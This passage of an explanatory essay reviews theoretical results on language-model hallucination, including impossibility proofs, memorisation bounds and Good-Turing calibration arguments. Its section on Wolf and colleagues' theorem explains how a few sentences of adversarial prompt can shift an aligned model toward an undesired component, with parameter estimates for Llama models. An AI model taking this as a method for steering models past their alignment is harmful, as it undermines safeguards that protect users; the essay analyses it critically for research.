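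People with no hostile intent can also write bad prompts. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training data and may mislead certain models because it resembles a familiar riddle. How much such questions affect the average hallucination rate depends on how often people ask them, which theorems about reachable outputs cannot establish.

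### Falsehoods that are valid responses

Copying a false sentence or writing it into a short story is a valid response when a user requests this. Translating a false sentence, listing common misconceptions and writing the wrong options for a multiple-choice test are similar. Kalai and colleagues say that training after the base model should stop confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, as in fiction.

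These cases are enough to invalidate the inference. A model could copy any text on request and answer "I don't know" to everything else. The elicitation claim would then hold in its strongest form for sentences short enough to fit in the context window. If abstention counts as valid, the model's average and worst-case hallucination rates would both be zero. It would be a poor assistant, but replacing some of its abstentions with correct answers would not change either rate.

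Surjectivity does not establish any of the conditions for a high hallucination rate. A falsehood $r$ counts against a model only if it belongs to the error set $E_c$ of the prompt $c$ that elicits it, which means that the user is asking a sincere question and the model offers $r$ as fact. The worst-case rate is high if the model does this with high probability for even one question. The average rate is high only if people also send such questions often.

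Even sincere questions can be hard to classify. Suppose a user writes, "Kalai's birthday is 3 July. What is his star sign?" The answer "Cancer" follows from the premise but is false, because his birthday is in autumn. Whether the answer belongs to $E_c$ depends on whether a valid response has to correct the premise. A sincere question after a long series of false statements is even harder to classify. A base model continues documents, and such a document is likely to continue with another false statement. Calling that statement a hallucination is reasonable if the user wanted the truth, but less so if the user wanted another false statement.

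### Prompts as evidence about the source of a text

A prompt can make undesired output more likely without requesting it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about this by treating the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

Here $s$ is a sequence of sentences, $P_-$ is an undesired component and $P_+$ is the rest. The components might correspond to unreliable and reliable websites in the training data. The number $\alpha$ is the weight of the undesired component before the model receives a prompt.

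A prompt is evidence about which component the text comes from. If $w(s)$ is the weight of the undesired component after prompt $s$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The left side is the odds in favour of the undesired component. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each sentence of the prompt adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the sentence's probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$, both given the sentences before it.

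Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence has a log-likelihood ratio of 2. The log odds start at about −13.8. Six sentences raise them to −1.8, or a weight of 14%. The seventh raises them to 0.2, just past even odds, for a weight of 55%. After ten sentences the weight is 99.8%. Each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller would delay even odds by only about three and a half sentences.

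To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They assume that $\alpha$ is positive and that the undesired component's expected score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. They also assume that the two components remain distinguishable. This means that, for text drawn from $P_-$, the expected log-likelihood ratio of the next sentence is always greater than some positive $\beta$, however long the text already is. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of

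$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, $\beta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 8.75, so nine sentences are enough. The guarantee covers only the next sentence that the model writes.

The proof follows the same arithmetic. If every sentence adds more than $\beta$ on average, sequences of $n$ sentences drawn from $P_-$ have an average total above $n\beta$. At least one sequence must therefore exceed $n\beta$, and for that sequence $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is below $e^{-n\beta}$, which equals $\alpha\varepsilon/4$ for the $n$ above. Wolf and colleagues show that the expected score of the whole model differs from that of the undesired component by at most

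$$2 \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

This is less than $\varepsilon/2$ for the chosen sequence. The undesired component scores at most $\gamma$, so the whole model scores below $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

If we also assume that the variance of the total log-likelihood ratio over $n$ sentences is below $n\sigma^2$, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from $P_-$ have this effect. The share is at least $1-\delta$ once the number of sentences exceeds both twice the bound above and $4\sigma^2/(\beta^2\delta)$. In the example, with $\sigma/\beta = 0.35$ (an estimate from the paper's experiments) and $\delta = 0.1$, these thresholds are 17.5 and 4.9, so 18 sentences are enough for at least 90% of the prompts.

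Generating several responses and keeping the one with the best score does not remove the problem. With $N$ responses, the bound on prompt length rises by $(\log N)/\beta$ sentences, which is about three and a half for a thousand responses at $\beta = 2$. Limiting prompt length can help if $\alpha$ is small enough. If a prompt has room for 50 sentences and each adds 2 to the log odds, the total increase is 100, which cannot reach even odds when $\alpha$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

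Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20 for behaviours such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration in Llama-family models. Since nobody can extract the true components from a real model, they fine-tuned models to show the undesired behaviour and used them as stand-ins. For agreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat, the estimates predicted a change after about three sentences, and the model's responses changed at a similar length. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism works for a broad disposition, which can show in almost every sentence, but a false date appears only where someone mentions the date.

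### The average weight after a prompt

The theorem gives no lower bound on the average hallucination rate. To see why, suppose that people's prompts follow the model's own distribution $P$. The average weight of the undesired component after a prompt is then

$$\sum_s P(s)\, w(s) = \sum_s \alpha P_-(s) = \alpha$$

because $w(s)$ is $\alpha P_-(s)/P(s)$ and the probabilities $P_-(s)$ add up to 1. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the average weight remains one in a million, even though some prompts bring it close to 1. The prompts that raise it to one half or more have a total probability of at most two in a million. Prompts typical of $P_-$ are rare in $P$ for the same reason that they are strong evidence for $P_-$, namely that $P_+$ seldom produces them.

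Real prompts do not follow the model's distribution, so the true average may be higher or lower. A hostile user can choose to send text typical of $P_-$, and then the theorem describes the result well. But any conclusion about ordinary users requires measuring the distribution of their prompts.

The behaviour score depends only on the sentence, so a false line in a requested story gets the same score as a false answer to a sincere question. To conclude from the theorem that the model hallucinates, one must again add the premise that the prompt asked for the truth.

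### Whether one false fact forms a component

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues apply the result to any behaviour that the model exhibits with finite probability, but positive probability alone is not enough. If a model ignored its prompt and wrote a false sentence one time in a thousand, falsehood would have a positive probability after every prompt, but no prompt would raise it above 0.001. No real chatbot ignores its prompt, but the example shows how much the result depends on the assumptions about the components.

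An isolated false fact does not meet those assumptions either. Let $P_-$ be a source that gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July and otherwise writes exactly as $P_+$ does. It answers a request for a pancake recipe with a good recipe, so its expected score is not always negative. The evidence for $P_-$ also stops accumulating. If the false date is a thousand times as probable under $P_-$ as under $P_+$, the first mention adds 6.9 to the log odds of $P_-$ and raises its weight from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Sentences on other subjects add nothing because both components give them the same probability. Repeating the date adds little because any source that has stated a date once is likely to repeat it. The weight therefore stays near 0.1%, however long the prompt is.

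One could instead define $P_-$ as text that gives the false date in every sentence. This would meet the condition on the score, but prompts drawn from it would only repeat the same false statement. If the model then repeats it too, it is doing something close to repeating text on request.

Wolf and colleagues also relax the condition on the evidence, letting the expected log-likelihood ratio of the next sentence fall as low as $\beta/n^\eta$ after $n$ sentences, for some $\eta$ below 1. The total from $n$ sentences is then at least about $\beta n^{1-\eta}$, which still grows without limit. With $\beta = 2$ and $\eta = 1/2$, a weight of one in a million reaches even odds after at most 48 sentences, instead of seven. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) later modelled how prompts change a persona's weight. In its model, too, the evidence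 grows more slowly than the number of examples in the prompt, to fit the power laws found in earlier experiments. The relaxed theorem may therefore describe real models better than the original, but it doesn't cover the isolated birthday, because there the evidence stops growing.

False facts are seldom isolated. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that unreliable sources share features such as style, and that models learn these sources as a group, called an untruthful persona. Such a persona could serve as $P_-$, since each error from a source, whatever the subject, would add evidence for it.

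In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then asked it 164 questions about unrelated facts. Before this training, an automated grader judged 39% of its answers truthful. Training on true answers raised this to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Human grading showed the same pattern. Training on ordinary question sets of the same size gave no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions have a false premise. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on false answers lowered truthfulness from 54% to 31%, while training on true answers raised it only to 59%, a gain well within the margin of error.

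These results suggest that some falsehoods have a common source inside the model, although fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and a prompt does not. A second experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that whether falsehoods share a source depends on the training data. They trained small transformers on arithmetic equations from invented authors. When some authors were reliable on every operation and others on none, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal vectors whether its next answer would be true. Prediction was harder when each author was reliable on different operations. The isolated birthday resembles this second case, because an error about one fact is not evidence of an error about another.

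Joshi and colleagues also limit their claim to falsehoods that the training data support, excluding those that a model fabricates. DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday look fabricated, since it gave three different dates in three attempts. An untruthful component might well make a false answer to that question more likely. But if the component spread its probability evenly over the 364 wrong dates, "03-07" would have a probability of at most 1/364, even with the component's weight close to 1. The model would then hallucinate almost every time it answered, although the prompt made no particular false date likely.

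## Proofs that every model errs on some prompts, and the reply from probability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many prompts, whatever its architecture and training data. This result seems close to the lower bound for all models that would refute the optimistic claim. In a 2025 reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Atsushi Suzuki and three colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it can't explain the errors users see. They note that Wikipedia and an article in *Nature* had both treated such results as a fundamental limit of language models.

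### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues treat a trained model as a function $h$ that gives one output for each prompt in finite time, which fits greedy decoding. The truth is another function, $f$, which gives the only correct answer to each prompt $s$. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, $h(s) \neq f(s)$ for at least one prompt $s$.

The proof starts from a list of all prompts, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, and a list of models, $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$. Each stage of a model's training has its own entry, so training a model further produces another model already on the list. The list of models must be computably enumerable, meaning a program with unlimited time could print it entry by entry. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input. Xu and colleagues count all existing language models among these.

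The table below shows the start of both lists, with invented numbers as answers.

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of $h_0$ | **4** | 3 | 1 |
| Answer of $h_1$ | 8 | **2** | 10 |
| Answer of $h_2$ | 1 | 7 | **9** |
| Truth that gives each model at least one error | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Truth that gives each model infinitely many errors | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer to $s_i$ is defined as $h_i$'s answer, shown in bold on the diagonal, plus 1. The correct answers are then 5, 3 and 10, so $h_0$ errs on $s_0$, $h_1$ on $s_1$ and $h_2$ on $s_2$. A model may be right off the diagonal, as $h_0$ is on $s_1$. The same rule gives every later model in the list at least one error. When the answers are strings, the correct answer is instead the string that follows $h_i$'s answer in the list of all strings.

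One error per model would be easy to dismiss, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. They choose a correct answer for $s_i$ that differs from the answers of $h_0$ through $h_i$. The last row of the table uses the smallest positive whole number that none of these models gives. For $s_2$, the models give 1, 10 and 9, so the correct answer is 2. Model $h_k$ now errs on $s_k$ and every later prompt, so it can be right only on the finitely many prompts before $s_k$, as $h_2$ is on $s_0$.

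No program can list all the functions that always finish, so Xu and colleagues cover the remaining models one at a time, with a different ground truth for each. Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which every computable model makes infinitely many errors against the same ground truth. No program can compute this ground truth, because it differs from every computable function.

### What the constructed truth is

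These proofs define correct answers without reference to facts about the world. If $s_i$ is "What is the capital of France?" and $h_i$ answers "Paris", the construction makes some other string correct, such as "Parit". The theorem shows that, for every model, some conceivable assignment of correct answers would make it wrong infinitely often, but it doesn't show that the actual correct answers do.

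To bridge this gap, Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one. In a sense it is, because the constructed $f$ is a mathematical function whose values a user could ask a model for. But to check the answer to "What is $f(s_{17})$?", the user would need the list of models and the first eighteen models' answers to that prompt. People have no reason to ask this, and prompts that nobody sends do not affect the hallucination rate.

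Xu and colleagues also name more natural tasks that are too hard for any model with polynomial running time. One is to list all strings of $n$ letters that use only "a" and "b". There are $2^n$ such strings, so writing them down takes exponential time. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they gave this task to Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. At $n = 7$, every model failed all three attempts.

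This result is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. The theory predicts failure once $n$ is large enough, but the 128 strings for $n = 7$ contain only 896 letters, which fit easily in the models' context windows. Xu and colleagues also asked the models to return the $n$th character of a string, which, by their theory, a model can learn to do without error. All five models failed to return the fifth character of 256-character strings. Since the models failed both at a task the theory rules out and at one it allows, their failures probably had some other cause. The researchers suggest that the models failed the second task because the training data contained too few examples of counting, or because the models fell short of their theoretical limits.

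The paper also proves that for any computably enumerable list of functions, some model can learn every function on the list without error from a finite number of examples. Such a model can go through the list and use the first function that fits all the examples so far. Each wrong function that comes before the true one gives a wrong answer to some prompt, and an example with that prompt eliminates it. So the impossibility result depends on letting the truth be any computable function, including one designed to differ from every function on the list.

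### The argument from the halting problem

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) uses the halting problem to construct a concrete case of unavoidable hallucination, according to Suzuki and colleagues. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

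*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument of this kind. Suppose a model classifies every program as "halts" or "runs forever" and is wrong about only finitely many. Then one could solve the halting problem by looking up those exceptions in a table of correct answers and using the model for all other programs. Since solving the halting problem is impossible, the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

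*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to models that sample their answers. If such a model gave the correct answer a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs, a program could again solve the halting problem by taking the more probable answer each time. So the correct answer has a probability of at most one half for infinitely many programs.

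This argument is stronger than the diagonal one in one respect, because whether a program halts doesn't depend on any list of models. People also ask whether programs will halt, and Mohsin and colleagues give the example "Will this loop terminate?"

But the argument does not identify any prompt that a model must get wrong. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million characters, so a finite table of all the correct answers exists, even if nobody knows how to compile it. A model that contained this table would make no errors on those programs. The same is true of any set of prompts with limited length, and therefore of any system with a limited context window. The diagonal argument has the same limitation, since a system that accepts only finitely many prompts can't err on infinitely many.

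A model can also avoid some errors by abstaining. It could run the program for a minute, answer "halts" if it stopped, and otherwise answer "I don't know". If "I don't know" counts as valid, this model never hallucinates about halting. Xu and colleagues allow for abstention by restricting their practical conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. Suzuki and colleagues assume that every prompt has at least one valid response. For a yes-or-no question that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle, a valid response could be to say that the axioms cannot settle it.

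### Consulting an outside source

Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about all computable models does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. Shi and colleagues turn this remark into an "oracle escape", stating that for some truth, every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with access to an oracle never does. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers certain questions correctly, including ones no program can answer.

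In their proof about the oracle, Shi and colleagues define the truth as whatever the oracle answers, so a model that copies the oracle is right by definition. They then treat retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, as a system of this kind. But a search engine with a fixed database is a computer program, so together with the model it forms another computable function, and the diagonal construction applies to that function too. How much retrieval helps depends on whether the database contains the facts users ask about and whether the search finds them.

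In their own experiment, the researchers gave Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, a collection of invented scientific facts, such as that the element "Aurorium" is a superconductor at room temperature, and asked it 1,000 questions. With retrieval, the model answered about 98.6% correctly. When the researchers instead trained the facts into the model, without retrieval, it answered about 81.0% correctly. With 15% noise in the data, the retrieval system scored 76.5%. The experiment tested only one small model on artificial facts, but the results suggest that retrieval can reduce errors substantially and is only as reliable as the documents it uses.

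### An error somewhere and a prompt for every sentence

The diagonal theorem and the elicitation claim both assert that certain prompts exist, but they are about different things. In the notation for valid responses, the diagonal theorem provides a truth for which

$$\text{for every model } h, \text{ there is a prompt } c \text{ such that } h(c) \notin V_c$$

The elicitation claim, under greedy decoding, is about one fixed model $h$:

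$$\text{for every sentence } r, \text{ there is a prompt } c \text{ such that } h(c) = r$$

The theorem guarantees that every model on the list gives wrong answers, but not that it gives any particular wrong answer. For example, a model that always answers "Hello." is on the list, so under the constructed truth it errs on infinitely many prompts, but no prompt makes it produce any other sentence.

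Shi and colleagues discuss a prompt that involves both ideas: "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Any sentence the model offers is one it can generate, so the attempt fails. If the elicitation claim is true for that model, no such sentence exists, and the model could respond accurately by pointing this out. Shi and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which leaves the model no way to succeed. If a valid response always exists, as Suzuki and colleagues assume, the prompt is no harder in principle than any other question with a false premise.

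### Why infinitely many errors can be rare

An infinite set of prompts can have a very small total probability, so Mohsin and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" does not follow from the infinite version of the diagonal theorem. Their printed proof of that version also has a flaw. It contradicts each model only once, because for prompt $k$ it selects model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$. The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this problem.

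Suzuki and colleagues explain this with whole numbers. Suppose a random process produces 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. The set of all numbers from $m$ upwards is infinite, but its probability is only $(1/2)^m$. For $m = 20$ that is about one in a million.

In the diagonal table, model $h_k$ errs on $s_k$ and every later prompt. If people send $s_0$ with probability 1/2, $s_1$ with probability 1/4 and so on, as before, then $h_k$ has a hallucination rate of at least $(1/2)^k$. This minimum is about one in a million for $h_{20}$ and about $10^{-30}$ for $h_{100}$. It is positive for every model on the list but approaches zero as $k$ grows. The theorem gives no positive lower bound that holds for all models, so it does not refute the optimistic claim.

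Adding probabilities to the diagonal argument itself doesn't help much. Shi and colleagues extend the argument to models that sample by declaring a model's most probable response to its own prompt incorrect. This guarantees a probability of error on that prompt of only one divided by the number of possible outputs, which is $10^{-40}$ for outputs of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000.

Suzuki and colleagues compare rare errors to the errors that engineers accept in data compression. Take 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, but Claude Shannon's source coding theorem implies that, for long sequences, about 0.47 bits per toss are enough to encode nearly every sequence that occurs in practice. A code of that length cannot represent most of the possible sequences, such as those with 500 tails, but these almost never occur. By analogy,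 a model could fail on infinitely many prompts without a typical user noticing. Suzuki and colleagues concede that whether this is acceptable may depend on the application. The analogy is weakest when someone is searching for prompts that fail, because those prompts are chosen deliberately and not at random like coin tosses.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues had already contrasted the impossibility of eliminating hallucination with results about learning to within a small error rate. They consider only the impossibility result relevant to whether hallucination can be eliminated, and they list the lack of a probabilistic perspective as a limitation of their work. The two sets of theorems are compatible, and the disagreement is about which should guide expectations of real systems.

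### A program that memorises its training data

Suzuki and colleagues point out that infinitely many errors can be rare, and they also prove that enough good data can make the hallucination rate arbitrarily small. Their hallucination probability is the rate $H_\mu$ for a model with one output per prompt. The training data consist of $m$ pairs $(S_i, Y_i)$ of a prompt and an answer. Each $S_i$ is an independent draw from the prompt distribution $\mu$, and each $Y_i$ is a valid response to $S_i$.

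These assumptions are strong, because real training data contain errors and users ask things that differ from the text that models learn from. Suzuki and colleagues admit that requiring every answer to be valid is demanding, and say that the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each prompt is valid. But they assume nothing about the truth, which need not follow any pattern and can even be the function from the diagonal argument that no program can compute.

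Their main result, Theorem 21, states that a single training method works for every truth and every prompt distribution $\mu$. For any positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, once the number of examples is large enough, the trained model has $H_\mu < \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky draw of training examples could leave out common prompts. In general, the number of examples needed depends on $\mu$. But if we know a minimum for the share of prompts up to each length, one number of examples is enough for every distribution that satisfies those minimums.

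The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every training pair in a dictionary. If a prompt exactly matches a stored one, the program returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns an empty string. If the training data include "When is Kalai's birthday?", it answers that question correctly but returns nothing for "On what day was Kalai born?" Suzuki and colleagues stress that the program is a tool for the proof and that they don't recommend using it. If an empty response counted as a valid abstention, the program would never hallucinate, but the theorem also covers truths for which an empty response is wrong.

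The program can err only on prompts that are missing from its training data, so the proof has to show that these become rare. First choose a length $n$ such that prompts longer than $n$ have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/2$. There are finitely many prompts up to that length, say $k$. Set aside the least likely of these, one after another, for as long as their total probability stays below $\varepsilon/2$. Adding the next one would bring the total to at least $\varepsilon/2$. Since that prompt is the most likely in a group of at most $k$, its probability is at least $\varepsilon/2k$, and so is that of every prompt that remains. The probability that $m$ training examples all miss a particular remaining prompt is at most

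$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2k}\right)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon/2k}$$

There are at most $k$ such prompts, so the probability that the data miss any of them is at most $k e^{-m\varepsilon/2k}$. This is below $\delta$ once

$$m > \frac{2k}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{k}{\delta}$$

The only possible errors are then on the long prompts and the ones set aside, which together have a probability below $\varepsilon$.

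### How many examples the program needs

Proposition 26 in the paper gives the number of examples explicitly. Let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of different characters, and suppose that at most a share $q$ of prompts is longer than $n$ characters. Then

$$m = \frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{q} \ln \frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{2q}$$

examples, rounded up, are enough for a hallucination rate of about $2q$ or less, with probability about $1 - 2q$ or more.

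Take an alphabet of 27 characters, the 26 letters and a space, and suppose that 99% of prompts have at most 20 characters, which is just enough for "when was kalai born" (19 characters). The term $27^{21}$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{30}$. With $q = 0.01$, the formula gives about $8 \times 10^{33}$ examples for a hallucination rate of 2%. Xu and colleagues describe the training data of large models as usually trillions of tokens, so the requirement is very roughly $10^{21}$ times as much. Every additional character multiplies it by more than 27. For prompts of up to 40 characters, the term $27^{41}$ alone is about $5 \times 10^{58}$.

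The number is so large because the formula allows for people sending all strings of 20 characters equally often, including gibberish. If a million different prompts made up 99% of what people send, one could set $k$ to a million in the proof. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.02, about 1.8 billion examples would then be enough, which is feasible. A memorising program could therefore do well on a narrow service where customers keep asking the same questions in the same words, but it would do badly as a general chatbot because people constantly write prompts that nobody has written before.

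### Whether a better method could manage with less

One might expect a cleverer training method to need far fewer examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that this is impossible without further assumptions, using a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result in learning theory. Take $2m$ prompts that people send equally often, and give the developer $m$ training examples. These cover at most half of the prompts. Now suppose that each prompt has $p$ possible answers and choose the correct one at random, independently for each prompt. The training data then contain no information about the other prompts, so any method is right on them only one time in $p$. The average hallucination rate is at least

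$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

For birthdays, which have 365 possible answers, this is 0.499. The figure is an average over all the ways of choosing the correct answers, so at least one choice gives a figure at least this high. When the possible answers are unlimited, Suzuki and colleagues put the expected rate in the worst case at one half or more, and the chance that the rate is at least 25% at one third or more.

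Since this works for any $m$, no fixed number of examples is enough for every prompt distribution. That is why the stronger form of Theorem 21 requires information about prompt length. Suzuki and colleagues do not consider this a practical obstacle, because one can measure the length of prompts without knowing anything about grammar or meaning.

Even with this information, the number of examples needed in the worst case is enormous. If we know only that 99% of prompts have at most 20 characters, the lower bound is on the order of $10^{28}$ examples. With fewer, every training method has an expected hallucination rate of about one half or more for some truth and some distribution. The memorising program's figure of $8 \times 10^{33}$ is a few hundred thousand times larger, but both numbers grow exponentially with prompt length.

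Suzuki and colleagues call their result nearly optimal, which is not always obvious from the bound itself. If we also know that at least half of all prompts have at most five characters, the lower bound falls to about 30 million examples, while the memorising program still needs $8 \times 10^{33}$. The bound falls this far because it only rules out success when the hallucination rate would be close to one half. The other half of the prompts may be spread evenly over all $27^{20}$ strings of 20 characters. To bring the rate down to 2%, the training data would then have to cover about 96% of those strings, which again takes more than $10^{28}$ examples.

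In a talk about the paper, Suzuki concluded that researchers should "simply continue improving the dataset and algorithm". The sample sizes show that most of the improvement has to come from the algorithm. More data of perfect quality would eventually make hallucination as rare as one likes, but a method that makes no use of patterns in language or in the facts would need far more data than people could collect. Suzuki and colleagues say their numbers do not mean that real models need this much data, because real models can exploit such patterns.

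How much patterns help depends on the question. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ ways to add two ten-digit numbers, but a model that has learned to carry digits can add a pair it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such rule, so a model that knows a thousand people's birthdays still cannot work out the next person's. For facts of this kind, a better method has little advantage over memorising. This is why Kalai and Vempala could derive a lower bound on hallucination from the facts that appear only once in the training data.

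## Lower bounds set by rare facts, training data and memory

A model has to guess more often at facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, when its training data leave out more of them. Nobody can directly count how much the data leave out, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the data, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

### Good-Turing estimation

Suppose a small training set contains 20 statements of people's birthdays, with these invented counts:

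| Person | Statements of the birthday |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 8 |
| Marie Curie | 5 |
| Charles Darwin | 3 |
| Four people with one obituary each | 1 each |

The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of birthdays that appear exactly once by the number of statements. This gives 4/20, so the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone not yet in the table.

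To see why, we can set one of the 20 statements aside and compare it with the other 19. If it is about Einstein, the others already contain his birthday. The birthday is new only if the statement comes from one of the four obituaries. Repeating this for each statement gives four new birthdays in 20 trials. The comparison is almost the same for the next statement, except that it has 20 predecessors instead of 19.

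In symbols, let $p_i$ be the probability that a statement concerns fact $i$, and let $n$ be the number of statements. The expected share of statements whose fact appears once, and the expected probability of meeting an unseen fact next, are

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

The sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, and the difference between them is at most $1/n$. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something unseen the missing mass. With 20 statements, chance makes the estimate rough, but Kalai and Vempala cite proofs that its error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the probabilities are.

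The estimate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people. Four of the seven people in the table (57%) appear only once, but they account for only 20% of the statements. The same distinction applies to Kalai and colleagues' example, in which "20% of birthday facts appear exactly once". Their formula uses the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

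The estimate also requires independent statements. If someone copied every document in the training set, no birthday would appear exactly once and the singleton rate would fall to zero, but the data would still be missing just as many birthdays. Kalai and Vempala note that real training data contain duplicates, although developers work hard to remove them.

### Why a calibrated model must guess

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the statements that a language model generates without a prompt. They group together all the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives to each group equals the group's total probability in the source of the training data.

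This is a modest requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is calibrated, and so is a model that spreads its probability evenly over all statements, true and false. The requirement applies to whole statements because a model can be calibrated on single tokens and still produce mostly gibberish, as older models that predicted each word from the previous two did.

Kalai and Vempala's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a source produces only statements like this, and a trillion plausible ones are missing from the training data. A million of these are true, and together they make up 20% of what the source will produce next. The model cannot distinguish them from the rest, so it gives every missing statement the same probability. To be calibrated, it must give the missing statements a total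 probability of 20%. Only a millionth of that falls on true statements, so almost 20% of what the model generates is false.

The model cannot avoid this by putting the whole 20% on a few unseen statements. Those statements are almost certainly false, and the source never produces false statements, so the model would be badly calibrated on them. If the model gives unseen statements no probability, it assigns them 20 percentage points less than the source does.

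To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and Vempala assume that the $n$ training documents are independent draws from a source that does not change. Each document contains at most one arbitrary statement, and every statement in the training data is true. False statements must greatly outnumber true ones, so let $R$ be an upper limit on the ratio of true to false. Their most important assumption, called regularity, is that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability in the source. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

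$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3R}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the last two terms are $300R$ and about $6.2/\sqrt{n}$. If the singleton rate is 20%, $R$ is one in a million, and there are 100 million documents, these terms subtract 0.03 and 0.06 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.9% of the time. The bound holds for any training method and architecture.

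Real data break most of these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala deliberately chose ideal conditions because they reasoned that errors in the data or unusual prompts would probably cause more hallucination. But they accept that breaking the regularity assumption could reduce hallucination. If there are many "predictable eaters", who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state lunches that it has never read about. Kalai and Vempala also exclude facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120523.

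The bound therefore varies with the type of fact. For posts about lunches, Kalai and Vempala imagine a singleton rate of one half, which would make about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches false. Article titles are repeated more often, because authors want readers to find their work, and even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV and in several indexes. Few titles would then appear only once, so calibration would not require a model to invent references. Models are still notorious for inventing them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that this may be because models lack the capacity to store all the titles.

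Birthdays also fit this theorem poorly. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so $300R$ is at least 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 20% gives a negative lower bound, which any hallucination rate satisfies.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that applies to birthdays, accounts for prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid response. They do this by comparing generating a valid response with recognizing one. The recognition test contains equal numbers of valid responses, drawn from the training distribution, and invalid ones, drawn at random from the set of errors. They assume that the training distribution contains no errors.

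Any language model can take this test. Suppose there is one prompt with $M$ possible errors. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above $1/M$, and rejects it otherwise. It can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in generation:

- If the classifier accepts a share $a$ of the errors, it accepts $aM$ of them. The model generates each with probability above $1/M$, so together they have a probability of at least $a$.
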